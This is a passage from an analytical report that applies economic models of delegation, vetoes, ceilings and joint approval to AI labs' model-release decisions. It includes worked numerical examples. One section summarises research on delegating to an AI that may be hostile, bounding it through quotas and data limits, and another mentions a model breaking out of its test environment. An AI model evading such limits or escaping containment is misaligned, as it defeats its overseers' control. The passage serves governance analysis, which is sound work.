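| 0.27 | 0.073 | 0.083 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.160 | 0.083 | 1 |

In this example, delegation is better whenever the advice contains any information, because with two or more intervals the second term alone is at least b². Once the bias reaches 0.25, the advice is worthless, but delegation still beats an uninformed choice until the bias reaches about 0.29. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) showed more generally that a principal should prefer delegation to communication unless the conflict is large relative to the principal's uncertainty.

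Taking the team's advice does worst relative to delegating the decision when the team nearly shares leadership's views. At a bias of 0.01, leadership loses 33 times as much by taking advice as by delegating, although both losses are small.

### Release or hold

Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2014), in *Accept or Reject?*, studied a principal who can only accept or reject a project and who consults a biased expert. They found that taking the expert's advice produces the same outcome as letting the expert decide whenever the advice influences the decision, and a better outcome when it doesn't.

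When the decision is a matter of degree, leadership can adjust its response to a precise report towards its own preference, and the team reports vaguely because it expects this. When the only options are to release or not, leadership can't make such small adjustments. The team recommends release exactly when it would have released the model itself, so always following its recommendation gives the same result as delegation. Leadership departs from the recommendation only when it expects to gain by doing so. Keeping the decision is therefore never worse for leadership if the team's information is free and leadership applies its own threshold consistently.

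In the running example, leadership's threshold is 1% and probabilities of harm range from 0% to 1.6%. Suppose the team's threshold is 0.5%. It recommends releasing 31.25% of models, which have an average probability of harm of 0.25% and are worth 0.75 each to the company. The models it recommends holding average 1.05%, just above leadership's threshold, so leadership agrees to hold them, though it would release almost half of them if it could see their individual probabilities. The company gets 0.234 per model whether leadership delegates or takes advice, compared with 0.200 if it releases everything.

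Now suppose the team's threshold is 0.1%. It recommends holding 93.75% of models, and these average only 0.85%. Releasing them is worth 0.15 each to leadership, so leadership overrules the team, releases everything and gets 0.200, compared with 0.059 if it had delegated. A team that objects to nearly every model gives leadership little reason to think any particular one is dangerous. Espitia (2026), in *Confidence and Organizations*, notes that delegation is valuable only to the extent that it lets an organisation use what the employee knows, and a team this strict would use very little of what it knows.

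Leadership stops following the team's advice when the team's threshold falls to 0.4%, where the models the team wants to hold average exactly 1%. Above that threshold, the company releases the same models whether the team has formal authority or only advises. This is another reason outsiders can learn so little from OpenAI's releases about who decides there.

The cut-off also depends on how dangerous models are in general. If probabilities ranged from 0% to 2.4%, the average would be 1.2%, and leadership would hold every model if it had no advice. It would then follow even the team with the 0.1% threshold, because advice to hold would match what leadership already planned to do, and any model that such a strict team recommended releasing would be very safe. Garfagnini and colleagues prove the corresponding result for an expert who leans towards acceptance. A safety team could therefore gain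 real authority as models become more dangerous, without any change in the company's rules.

A very strict team would do better, by its own standards, if it could be more lenient. Suppose the team with the 0.1% threshold could commit to recommending a hold only above 0.4%. Leadership would then have no reason to overrule it, and the team would hold the riskiest 75% of models instead of none. Since the team counts serious harm as a loss of 999, the average value of a model to the team would rise from −7 to −0.25. Garfagnini and colleagues show that an expert too biased for the principal to listen to would choose to adopt the largest bias the principal would still listen to. The commitment is hard to keep because when a model comes in at 0.2%, the team would want to hold it, and leadership would believe the recommendation. The team could make its promise more credible by publishing its test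 criteria before it sees the results.

A more informative test could also make delegation worthwhile, even if neither side changed its threshold. In *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, Xu (2024) studies when a principal should delegate a decision instead of making it alone, without advice. In Xu's model, the agent sees one of two possible results. Delegation is worthwhile only if the two results lead the agent to different decisions and the principal would make the same decisions after seeing them. Suppose the safety team would hold any model with a probability of harm above 0.1%, and the company would hold any above 1%. A test that puts the probability at either 0.05% or 1.5% meets the condition, because both sides would release the first model and hold the second. A test that puts it at either 0.3% or 1.5% does not, because the team would hold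 both models.

### A third option and leaders' own knowledge

If leadership can restrict access to a model, it can use advice it would otherwise ignore. If a restricted release again keeps half the benefit and a fifth of the loss, leadership prefers it for every model in the example with a risk above about 0.6%. The team with the 0.1% threshold prefers full release when the risk is below about 0.06%, restricted release when it is between that and about 0.25%, and a hold when it is higher.

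Leadership never agrees to a hold in this case, but it listens when the team opposes a full release. The models the team would not release in full average 0.83%, and for those leadership also prefers a restricted release. The company gets 0.356 per model by taking advice, 0.338 by restricting every model without asking, and 0.093 by delegating. Keeping the decision is still better than delegating it, but the team now has some influence, where previously it had none. With many levels of access, however, the choice would approach a sliding scale, and Dessein's argument for delegating to a team with a small bias should apply again.

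Leaders may also know things the team doesn't. Suppose they learn that a model would bring twice the usual benefit because defenders urgently need it. Their threshold rises to about 2%, so they would release any model in the example. This is worth 1.19 to them on average, compared with 0.55 if the team decides and keeps its 0.5% threshold. The leaders could tell the team about the benefit, but if they want a release, they have a reason to exaggerate it.

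Garfagnini and colleagues analyse a principal who has her own evidence about a project's quality and follows the expert's recommendation only when that evidence is inconclusive. They find that advice with more than two grades is then better than handing over the doubtful cases. In their main worked example, unconditional delegation is never the best arrangement, even for a principal who can commit in advance, because her own evidence is sometimes strong enough to settle the matter. A chief executive who knows something about a model's risk that the team doesn't should therefore keep the decision, though one who wrongly believes this may overrule good advice.

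### How people give and take advice in the laboratory

These results assume that the team recommends whatever serves its interests, but people seem to be more honest than that, at least in experiments. *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026) reports an experiment with 466 participants at the University of Amsterdam. Each manager had to choose among three projects, and only the worker knew which of four situations they were in. Both wanted the same project in three of the situations and different projects in the fourth, which had a 25%, 40% or 60% chance of occurring. The manager could hear the worker's message and then choose, or could let the worker choose, with or without restrictions.

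Workers almost always told the truth when their interests matched the manager's and distorted it mainly when interests conflicted. Their messages were more informative than the simplest versions of the theory predict. Managers often kept the decision and did not clearly delegate more when conflict was less likely. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof suggest that a modest share of managers who take messages at face value may be enough to keep communication useful, because even self-interested workers then benefit from being clear when interests match.

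The experiment is only loosely comparable to a decision about releasing an AI model. Participants earned about 20 to 26 euros on average and had a new, randomly chosen partner in each round. A safety team advises the same leaders on one model after another, so it has more reason to protect a reputation for accuracy, which probably makes its advice more reliable. But the team also cares far more about the outcome than the participants did, which could make its advice less reliable.

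### Choosing the release date

A company can release a held model later, so it often decides when to release a model and not only whether to. Grenadier, Malenko and Malenko (2016), in *Timing Decisions in Organizations*, found that delegating such a decision adds nothing if the agent prefers to act later than the principal, but can help if the agent prefers to act earlier.

In the main model, acting at time t gives the principal a payoff of θX(t) − I. Both sides can see X(t), which varies randomly over time, such as the oil price for a company deciding when to drill. I is the cost of acting, and θ is the project's quality, which only the agent knows. The agent's payoff is θX(t) − I + b, so an agent with a negative b wants to wait longer than the principal does.

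They also give a simpler example, which applies easily to a model release. Suppose leadership's ideal release date is equally likely to fall anywhere between one and two months after training ends. The team knows this date but would prefer to release the model an eighth of a month (about four days) later. Leadership's loss is the square of the gap, in months, between the actual and ideal dates. If the team reports once, at the start, it can credibly indicate only whether the ideal date is before or after 1.25 months, and leadership's expected loss is about 0.036. If leadership lets the team decide, its loss is about 0.016.

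If the team can speak at any time, it says "wait" until its own preferred date and then says "release". Leadership then learns that its own ideal date passed four days ago. Waiting longer would only make things worse, so it releases the model immediately. The team gets the date it wants by being honest, so it has no reason to mislead leadership. If leadership hasn't heard "release" by 1.875 months, it releases the model anyway, because what it could still learn is no longer worth the delay. Leadership's expected loss falls to about 0.013, slightly lower than under delegation.

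An impatient team can't communicate this well. If it wanted to release four days earlier than leadership would and said so honestly, leadership would work out its own ideal date and wait for it. The team would expect this, so it would distort its advice. Grenadier and colleagues find that, in their main model, repeated communication with an impatient agent works no better than a single report, so delegating the decision can be better if the agent's bias is small.

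A cautious safety team usually wants a later release, so on this theory leadership should keep control of the release date. The theory favors delegating decisions to stop something, such as pausing a training run or withdrawing a model, because the team wants to act sooner than leadership does. In a 2015 draft of their paper, Grenadier and colleagues concluded that companies should never delegate decisions such as plant closures but might delegate product launches. They had in mind managers who are slow to close plants and quick to launch products. A safety team has the opposite leanings, so the opposite advice applies. OpenAI's rule that staff should pause training after an unresolved security alarm fits this, although the need for speed would justify the rule on its own.

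For a release decision, the model's least realistic assumption is that the agent knows everything from the start. In the model, each day that the team says "wait", leadership learns that the project is less promising than it might have been. A real safety team learns as it tests, so "wait" may mean that the team has found a problem, or only that the tests are slow. Leadership can't easily tell the difference, and a team that wants to hold back an AI model can keep asking for one more test.

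Delay can also reduce a release's value more than the theory allows for. Grenadier and colleagues can represent an opportunity that might disappear by making the principal less patient, but a new AI model may lose much of its value within months as rivals catch up. If the team wants to wait much longer than leadership does, the theory predicts that leadership will stop listening to the team and choose a release date on its own.

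Acting is also irreversible in the model. This is accurate for open weights, since nobody can recall downloaded copies. A company that hosts an AI model on its own servers can withdraw it, although it can't undo any harm already done. If a trial release is easy to reverse, leadership has less reason to wait for the team's approval, and the team's advice on timing probably has less influence.

Grenadier and colleagues also consider what happens if the principal might learn the truth from another source. The agent then recommends action sooner, because the principal may not wait for him. An outside evaluator with access to a company's models could therefore help leadership both by reporting what it finds and by giving the safety team a reason not to drag out its own assessment.

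The result moderately supports leaving the release date with leadership. It applies best to a team that finishes its tests early and then disagrees about how long to wait, and much less to one still finding out what the model can do.

### What would restore the case for delegation

When there are only two options, leadership does at least as well by keeping the decision as by giving it to the team, but only if several assumptions hold. Two of them are discussed later. One is that the team gets its information without effort, but people may investigate less carefully if leaders can ignore what they find. The other is that leadership sticks to its own threshold, which it may abandon when a rival is about to launch.

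Leadership also has to judge the team correctly. Herrmann and colleagues point out that the classic models assume the principal knows the agent's bias. Leadership can still choose well when it is unsure of the bias, as long as it has the odds right. If the team's threshold is equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.5%, for example, overruling holds yields 0.200, while delegating yields an average of 0.147. But a mistaken belief can lead to the wrong choice. A chief executive who is convinced that a team with a 0.5% threshold has one of 0.1% will overrule its holds, and the company will get 0.200 instead of the 0.234 it would get by delegating. Leaders who remember a team's objections better than its approvals could easily make this mistake. A written record of the team's past estimates would help them avoid it.

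Leadership also needs time to hear and understand the advice. It usually has that time before a release, but not when a model is breaking out of its test environment.

The argument so far also treats the release as an isolated decision. *Strategic control and strategic communication* (Alonso, 2009) shows that a principal can sometimes get better advice on one decision by giving the agent control over a related one. This works when the two activities are complementary, meaning that more of one makes the other more valuable, and it backfires when they are substitutes. Safeguards and release may well be complementary, since better safeguards make a model more worth releasing. A company might therefore get franker advice about the release by letting the safety team set the safeguards while leadership keeps the release decision. Setting safeguards is also closer to a sliding-scale decision, and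 delegation has the advantage in those anyway.

These comparisons count only the company's gains, a limitation that matters most if the company's threshold is wrong for everyone else. In the earlier example with outsiders, a safe release was worth 3 units to everyone taken together, and serious harm was a loss of 999. When leadership overrules the team with the 0.1% threshold and releases every model, the company gains 0.200 per model, but everyone together loses about 5.0. If the team decides instead, the company gains only 0.059 per model, and everyone together gains about 0.16. The company has no reason of its own to accept the smaller gain, so people outside it, such as regulators, would have to make the case for letting the team decide.

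## Limits on delegated authority: ranges, vetoes and overrides

A company can also hand over part of a decision. It might let the safety team choose any safeguards but not a permanent hold, or let it delay a release by at most two months. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, study which actions a principal should permit when the agent is better informed but biased. The principal commits to a list of permitted actions, which economists call a delegation set, and the agent picks the one he likes best.

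### A ceiling on caution

In the earlier example of a sliding scale for restrictions, leadership's ideal setting, θ, is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the team wants θ + b. Each side's loss is the squared distance between the chosen setting and its ideal, so leadership loses b² if the team can choose any setting.

Now let leadership set a ceiling, c. The team picks θ + b when that is below c and picks c otherwise, so the ceiling binds whenever θ is above c − b. In those cases θ averages (1 + c − b)/2. The best ceiling equals this average, because leadership would choose that setting if it knew only that the ceiling was binding. Solving c = (1 + c − b)/2 gives

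c = 1 − b.

For a team with a bias of 0.1, the ceiling is 0.9. The team gets its way with probability 1 − 2b, and leadership loses b² each time. In the remaining cases the setting is 1 − b and θ lies within b of it, which adds 2b³/3. Leadership's expected loss is therefore

b²(1 − 2b) + 2b³/3 = b² − 4b³/3.

At b = 0.1 the ceiling cuts the loss from 0.0100 to 0.0087. Taking the team's advice on the same decision costs 0.031.

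| Team's bias | Best ceiling | Loss without a ceiling | Loss with the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0100 | 0.0087 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.160 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

A ceiling matters little when the team nearly agrees with leadership, but much more as their disagreement grows. Without a ceiling, delegation is worse than an uninformed choice once the bias passes about 0.29. Adding a ceiling keeps delegation better than an uninformed choice until the bias reaches 0.5, at which point the ceiling leaves the team no choice.

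The example about release dates had the same ceiling. Leadership stopped waiting at 1.875 months, which is the two-month upper end of the range minus the team's bias of an eighth of a month.

*Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) credits Bengt Holmström with proving in 1977 that, in this setting, the best set of actions to let an agent choose from is a single unbroken range. Melumad and Shibano (1991) allowed the agent's bias to vary with the circumstances and found that a range remains best unless the bias varies a lot, in which case the principal should permit only two actions. For example, a safety team might want much the same moderate restrictions on every model, however dangerous. If leadership permitted only light or strict restrictions, the team's choices would show which models it thought were more dangerous.

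Leadership must also accept any choice the team makes below the ceiling. If it corrects those choices for the team's bias, the team will start to distort them to offset the corrections, and its decisions will again be only advice.

### Closer teams, wider limits

The ceiling of 1 − b is an instance of what political scientists call the ally principle: a principal should give an agent more discretion the closer their preferences are. It's a sensible default, but it assumes the agent already has the information.

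In Ball and Gao's model, the agent must work to learn θ and may fail. The principal can encourage this work by forbidding the middle settings that an uninformed agent would fall back on. If the two have identical preferences, this hurts the principal too, because she would want the same fallback. If the agent is slightly more cautious than she is, she can forbid his fallback and still allow her own. Ball and Gao prove that for a range of effort costs, the principal prefers a slightly biased agent to an unbiased one.

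The effect is small, though. In their worked example, the best bias never exceeds about 0.045. Near its peak, the gain from choosing a biased agent is about 0.0007 on the scale used here, which equals the principal's loss from an informed agent with a bias of 0.027. This gain doesn't justify seeking out a team that disagrees with the company, but a small disagreement isn't much cause for worry either.

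Limits also have to hold in practice. *Expertise, Subversion, and Bureaucratic Discretion* (Gailmard, 2001) models a legislature that sets bounds for an expert bureaucrat, who can overstep them at a cost. In the model, bureaucrats want overstepping to be difficult, because its ease affects how much discretion they get. A safety team that could stretch any deadline by asking for one more test might likewise benefit from giving up that option. Gailmard also finds that a legislature with more divergent preferences investigates more for itself and then delegates less.

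### Floors, ceilings and the release menu

For a finished model, the limits can cover staged access, extra safeguards and delay. A cap on these measures restrains an over-cautious team. For example, if the ideal delay is equally likely to be anywhere from zero to ten weeks and the team always wants one week more than the ideal, leadership should let it delay a release by up to nine weeks.

A floor, such as a minimum delay, restrains a team that is too eager to release. If the team wanted a delay one week shorter than leadership did, leadership should insist on a delay of at least one week. Such a floor would have little effect on a cautious team. The companies' published frameworks consist largely of floors, such as the safeguards OpenAI requires for a model at its High level. Floors are the right kind of limit when an eager chief executive decides on releases, but a company that delegated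 those decisions to its safety team would need ceilings as well.

In the running example, when restricted release was an option, delegating to the team with the 0.1% threshold gave the company only 0.093 per model, because the team held most of them. If leadership removes the option to hold, the team restricts nearly every model, and the company gets 0.356, as much as it gets by taking the team's advice. Leadership loses nothing by removing the hold here, since no model in the example is dangerous enough for it to prefer a hold to a restricted release.

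With more dangerous models, leadership would want to let some teams keep the option to hold a release. Suppose risks ranged evenly from 0% to 4%, so that leadership itself would hold models above about 2.5%. A team with a threshold of 0.5% would hold every model above about 1.2%. Those models average 2.6% risk, which is above leadership's own cutoff, so leadership should permit the holds. The team with the 0.1% threshold would hold every model above 0.25%, and those average only 2.1%, so leadership should forbid the holds. Both decisions apply the ally principle to a menu of three items.

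### When leadership doesn't know the team's bias

If leadership can assign probabilities to the team's possible biases, the earlier calculation still works. The best ceiling is 1 minus the square root of the average squared bias. If the bias is equally likely to be 0 or 0.2, the best ceiling is 0.86, somewhat stricter than the 0.9 for a known bias of 0.1. Large biases affect the ceiling disproportionately because losses grow with the square of the distance.

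*Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers the case where leadership has no idea how common dangerous models are, and looks for the rule with the smallest worst-case loss. Under any fixed rule that lets the safety team's information affect the decision, leadership can lose at least b². Full delegation never loses more than that, so no fixed rule has a smaller worst-case loss when b is at most 0.5. When b is above 0.5, fixing the setting at the midpoint has the smallest worst-case loss. These results don't prove that a ceiling helps, but they give no reason to abandon one. The ceiling of 0.9 also keeps leadership's loss to at most 0.01, and it does better than full delegation on average if risks are spread evenly.

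He and colleagues show that a lottery over rules can lower the worst-case loss. Their best rule always offers a default setting, excludes everything just above it, and sometimes permits a range of stricter settings whose limits are random. Under such a rule, a safety team could accept the standard safeguards or ask for a much stricter package, and leadership would grant only some requests. At a bias of 0.5, the lottery cuts the worst-case loss by a third, from 0.25 to about 0.17. At a bias of 0.1, it cuts the loss by only about 0.01%. A company would find it hard to defend a lottery over safeguards to a regulator, and would gain almost nothing from one if its safety team broadly agreed with leadership.

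Their result for an unknown bias is more practical. If the principal knows only the largest bias the agent might have, she should use the rule designed for that bias. This protects against a team that is stricter than expected, but leadership must know the direction of the bias. If the team could be either too cautious or too eager, leadership needs a floor as well as a ceiling.

In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) study a designer who delegates to an AI without knowing whether it shares the designer's aims or will try to do as much damage as possible. The AI chooses which members of a group receive a treatment that helps some people and harms others. The designer can fix the share of people treated and limit how much the AI can learn from its data about who will benefit.

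Fixing the share of a group that an AI may treat limits the damage but doesn't improve the ratio of possible gain to possible loss, whereas limiting the AI's data does. In one example, the treatment helps four-ninths of the group. If the AI may treat four-ninths of the group using any data it likes, the payoff is +4/9 with a friendly AI and −4/9 with a hostile one. If the designer limits the data so that treatment will succeed for at least a third of any subgroup the AI can pick out, and lets it treat a sixth of the group, the payoffs are +1/6 and −1/18.

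A quota works far better on a human safety team, which is not hostile in this sense. The team in the running example ranks models by risk exactly as leadership does and disagrees only about how risky a model must be to hold. If leadership lets the team hold at most 37.5% of models, the team will hold the riskiest 37.5%, which are the ones leadership would hold if it could see the risks. Over many models, the company averages 0.3125 per model, the most it could get with full information. If the team could instead hold three of every eight models, and could see all eight before choosing, the company would still average about 0.29.

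Real releases come one at a time, so a team with a quota of holds has to guess whether a worse model is on the way. Leadership also has to know roughly how many models deserve a hold. If several dangerous models arrived in one year, leadership would have to hold some itself. Even so, a quota gives the team a reason to save its holds for the models that worry it most.

Fudenberg and Liang also conclude that a designer should delegate first in cases near the decision threshold, where the default choice is worth least, and this partly applies here. If minor updates carry an average risk of 0.2% and new frontier models 0.9%, the company loses 0.8 from a mistaken hold on an update and only 0.1 from one on a frontier model, so it should give the team authority over frontier models first. Fudenberg and Liang's advice is too cautious about classes of model far above the threshold, which a hostile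 agent might release but an over-cautious team would hold, as leadership would.

Restricting the data makes little sense for a safety team, because the team produces the data. The nearest equivalent is a list of grounds on which the team may hold back a model. Fudenberg and Liang leave open what happens when an agent is partly aligned or when the principal can learn from repeated decisions, and both conditions apply to a safety team.

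### Requiring two approvals

A company can also limit a team's power by sharing the decision between two parties. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) compares organisations in which every reviewer must approve a project with those in which one approval is enough. Suppose two reviewers judge models independently, and each passes 90% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones. An unsafe model here is one that leadership would hold if it knew the risk. If both reviewers must approve, 81% of safe models (0.9 × 0.9) and 4% of unsafe ones (0.2 × 0.2) pass. If one approval is enough, 99% of safe models and 36% of unsafe ones pass.

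Either-party approval and joint approval give different results only when the reviewers split, which happens for 18% of safe models and 32% of unsafe ones. The choice between them therefore depends on whether models with split verdicts are worth releasing. In the running example, 62.5% of models are safe. Releasing a safe model gains the company 0.5 on average, and releasing an unsafe one loses it 0.3. The company therefore benefits on average from releasing models with split verdicts, and it gets 0.269 per model with either-party approval and 0.249 with joint approval. But joint approval becomes the better rule if the loss from serious harm, L, rises from 99 to 110. A company that counted even a little of the harm to outsiders would therefore prefer joint approval.

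A veto held by one of two reviewers has the same error rates as joint approval, as Sah and Stiglitz point out, provided that both reviewers reach a verdict on every model. The results differ when a reviewer runs out of time. Suppose the safety reviewer reaches no verdict on 10% of models. Joint approval then passes about 73% of safe models and 3.6% of unsafe ones, while a veto passes about 82% and 5.6%. Joint approval therefore gives leaders a reason to staff the safety team adequately, but under a veto they may gain from keeping the team too busy to finish its reviews.

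Reviewers may also change their standards. Sah and Stiglitz show that it is rational to apply a lower bar when someone else will recheck the project than when nobody will. If joint approval led each reviewer to pass 95% of safe models and 35% of unsafe ones, both reviewers would approve about 12% of unsafe models instead of 4%.

If a third reviewer is added and two approvals are required, 97.2% of safe models and 10.4% of unsafe ones pass, so both error rates are lower than with a single reviewer. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) show that a committee should require more than a majority if an average project would lose money and members pass bad projects more often than they reject good ones. The case for near-unanimity gets stronger as models become more dangerous.

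All these figures assume that the reviewers make independent mistakes, but two people who read the same test report probably won't. The table shows how the figures change as the reviewers' verdicts on models of the same kind become correlated.

| Correlation between verdicts | Joint approval: safe passed | Joint approval: unsafe passed | Either approval: safe passed | Either approval: unsafe passed |
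|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81% | 4% | 99% | 36% |
| 0.5 | 85.5% | 12% | 94.5% | 28% |
| 1 | 90% | 20% | 90% | 20% |

If the reviewers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, joint approval lets through three times as many unsafe models as it would with independent reviewers. At a correlation of 1, the second reviewer adds nothing. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) describes the same problem in panels of AI models that grade AI output, where correlated errors can make nine judges worth only about two independent ones. A second reviewer is therefore much more useful with separate evidence, such as an outside evaluator's tests.

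### Should it be easier to stop than to go?

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, divided the work among a technical team, the Safety Advisory Group, leadership and the board, much as OpenAI does now. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that this arrangement treated decisions to proceed and decisions to halt alike. He wanted all four bodies to sign off on any potentially risky release, and each to have a "big red button" that would halt work in an emergency. He cited the Challenger launch, which engineers could advise on but not block.

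The strongest argument on his side is that a company can lift a hold later but can't undo a catastrophe. Leaders under pressure to launch may also give harm less weight than they otherwise would.

However, a leadership that applies its 1% threshold already treats serious harm as 99 times as important as the benefit of a safe release. A veto makes its decisions even more cautious. If four bodies each independently passed 90% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones, and all four had to agree, the company would release only 0.16% of unsafe models but would also hold back 34% of safe ones. In practice, the bodies' mistakes would be correlated, so the company would hold back fewer safe models and release more unsafe ones.

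A veto also transfers more power than it seems to. In the running example, leadership would release anything that the team with the 0.1% threshold would approve, so a veto gives that team as much power as full delegation, which would add only the right to order a release. Either way, the company gets 0.059 per model, and 56.25% of all models are false holds. But a team that is too eager to release could do no harm with a veto, because it would never want to block a model that leadership wanted to release.

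thezvi allows for some of this. He says that reviewers can disagree without using their vetoes, and that leadership should keep reasonable decisions. But a reviewer who pays nothing for a veto has little reason to hold back. Suppose each hold costs the team k, where a safe release is worth 1 to it. The team will then hold only models with a risk above (1 + k)/1000. A cost of 3 raises its threshold to 0.4%, at which the company does as well as it would by releasing everything, and a cost of 9 raises it to leadership's 1%.

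Requiring signed reasons or a hearing before the board would impose a modest burden of this kind. A quota does too, because using a hold now leaves one fewer for later. The burden can also be too heavy. If staff feared for their jobs whenever they blocked a launch, k might be 19, and they would let through models with a risk of almost 2%.

### Overrides and expiry dates

An override addresses the worry about false holds, but it should belong to someone other than the company's leadership, such as the board. If leadership can lift the team's veto whenever it likes, the veto is only advice, and the company is back to releasing everything for 0.200 per model. thezvi remarks that in theory whoever can overrule a decision is really making it. That is true only if the board is well informed and willing to act, and he asks how OpenAI would ensure both.

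Suppose the board shares leadership's threshold and reviews every veto. Each review delays the model, which lowers the company's payoff by 0.05, and the board establishes the true risk in 80% of cases. The company gets 0.215 per model if the veto stands when the board can't tell, and 0.243 if it lapses. Both are better than having no veto. If the board could establish the risk in only half the cases, a veto that lapses would still be better than none, but one that stands would be worse.

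Whether an unresolved veto should stand or lapse depends on the average risk of the models the team blocks, just as leadership's response to advice did. In the running example the veto should lapse, but if risks ranged up to 2.4%, it should stand until someone lifts it. A company could therefore begin with vetoes that lapse and switch to ones that stand as its models become more dangerous.

A time limit also protects leadership from a team that keeps asking for more tests. But leaders who want a release can simply wait, so the time limit should start only when the team has the access and staff it needs. The red button is also a temporary veto, since thezvi wants a halt to last "until due consideration can be given". A halt of a few days does little harm even when it's a mistake.

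The rule could also be that when a veto expires, the disputed model is released only to selected customers. For the models that the strictest team would block, a restricted release is worth 0.33 each to the company, and a full release 0.15. This rule would therefore serve the company better than a full release or an indefinite hold. It would also let the team gather evidence from real use before the next decision.

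## Delegating to bind the company under pressure

Leadership never does worse by keeping the release decision than by delegating it, as long as it applies its own threshold. But a chief executive who sets a 1% threshold in January may not apply it in June, when a rival is about to launch and investors are asking about revenue. This is a commitment problem, because leadership can foresee that it will later abandon a rule it now thinks right. One remedy is to delegate the decision to people who will keep to the rule.

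*Delegation versus communication in the organization of government* (2008) distinguishes delegating to bind oneself from delegating for informational reasons, which Dessein studied. In research on central banks and competing firms, the principal delegates because the agent's aims differ from its own.

### What the argument assumes

The argument for binding the company has five premises:

1. Leadership has a release threshold that it endorses in advance.
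2. Launch pressure will raise that threshold.
3. The rise is a temptation and not a response to new information.
4. The safety team's threshold will stay where it is.
5. Leadership cannot cheaply take the decision back.

Companies rarely state a threshold as a number. A standard such as OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize" can loosen under pressure without anyone noticing, even the people who apply it. Leaders who want to bind themselves first have to write down a more definite standard.

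There is good reason to expect leaders to give in to pressure. McCallum (2010) argues in *The Rationale for Independent Monetary Policy* that an impatient central bank loosens policy too much because output and employment rise within two or three months, while inflation follows only after a year or two. Similarly, a model launch brings revenue and press coverage in the first week, while serious misuse may take months to appear. Still, leaders sometimes resist. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, described the company's September pause as having a "real competitive cost".

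It is hard to show that a change of mind is a temptation, because it feels like a reason to the person having it. A rival's launch can also carry real information, for instance if attackers will soon have a strong model and defenders need one too. Leaders could list in advance what would justify a higher threshold. The list might include an urgent need among defenders, but it would not include a weak financial quarter. If leaders would have been embarrassed to put a reason on the list, it is probably a temptation when it comes up later.

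The safety team may also feel competitive pressure. Its members may own shares in the company, and they hear the same talk about rivals. OpenAI instructs its Safety Advisory Group to consider the baseline risk from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, so giving that group the final decision would not keep competition from influencing releases.

### A launch under pressure

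In the running example, a team with a 0.5% threshold gives the company 0.234 per model, whether the team decides or only advises. If launch pressure raises B, the value leadership puts on a safe release, from 1 to 3, leadership's threshold rises to 3/102, or 2.9%. No model in the example is that risky, so leadership ignores the team's advice and releases everything. Valued at the original B of 1, this gives the company 0.200 per model, compared with 0.234 if leadership had delegated the decision.

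But the rise in B may be real. Each release is then worth 3 − 102p, and releasing every model yields 2.18 per model, while following the team's decisions yields only 0.86. Delegation therefore loses 1.33 per model if the rise is real and gains 0.034 if it is a temptation. Leadership should keep the decision unless it is more than 97% sure that the rise would be a temptation.

The balance changes if models are more dangerous. The table repeats the comparison for risks spread evenly up to 4%. A leadership under pressure would still release all of these models, because the ones the team wants to hold back have an average risk of 2.25%.

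| Range of risk | Rise in B | Leadership decides | Team decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 1.6% | Temptation | 0.200 | 0.234 |
| 0% to 1.6% | Real | 2.18 | 0.86 |
| 0% to 4% | Temptation | −1.00 | 0.09 |
| 0% to 4% | Real | 0.96 | 0.34 |

With the riskier models, delegation is better as long as the chance that the rise is real is below about 64%. With the safer models, the limit is about 2.5%. The case for binding the company is weak when an average model is worth releasing anyway, and strong when releasing every model would be a serious mistake.

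These figures assume that the team sticks to 0.5% whatever happens. If it recognised a real rise in B and tripled its own estimate of the benefit, it would raise its threshold to about 1.5%. With the original range of risks, it would earn the company 2.08 of the available 2.18. The ideal delegate ignores pressure but responds to facts, and such people may be hard to find.

### The conservative central banker

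The standard formal model of this kind of delegation comes from monetary policy. Governments want low inflation and high employment. Once workers have agreed to wages based on low expected inflation, a government can raise employment by letting prices rise faster than expected. But workers foresee this and ask for higher wages, so the country ends up with inflation and no extra jobs.

Rotondi (2000), in *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*, sets out a simple version. Output is y = α(π − πᵉ), where π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expect, and zero is the normal level of output. The government's loss is

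π² + λ(y − ȳ)²,

where ȳ is the output it would like and λ is the weight it puts on output. If people know these preferences, inflation settles at λαȳ and output stays at zero. With α and λ both 1 and a target 2 points above normal, the country gets 2% inflation for nothing. If the government hands policy to a central banker whose λ is only 0.25, inflation falls to 0.5%.

A banker with a λ of zero would remove inflation entirely but do nothing about a recession. When a random shock hits output in this example, a banker with a λ of 1 offsets half of it, and one with a λ of 0.25 offsets a fifth. Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proved that the best banker gives inflation a "large, but finite" weight.

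The proof shows that the best banker puts more weight on inflation than society does but still cares about employment. A banker who shares society's preferences already responds to shocks the way society likes best, so making the banker slightly stricter on inflation barely worsens that response and noticeably lowers average inflation. If the banker cares only about inflation, giving employment a little weight adds almost no inflation and makes employment noticeably more stable.

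Rogoff's banker feels the same temptation as the government, but less strongly. A safety team may be in the same position. Suppose that for half of all models, launch pressure makes everyone, including the team, value a safe release twice as much. A team that normally shares leadership's 1% threshold will release every model under pressure, and the company will average 0.256 per model. If the team's normal threshold is 0.6%, it rises to about 1.2% under pressure, and the average is 0.281, the highest for any normal threshold. With a normal threshold of 0.1%, the average is only 0.086.

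A company should want a safety team somewhat stricter than itself if it expects the team to feel some of the pressure. If the team felt none, the best team would have the same threshold as leadership, and the company would get 0.3125.

### Delegates and competitors

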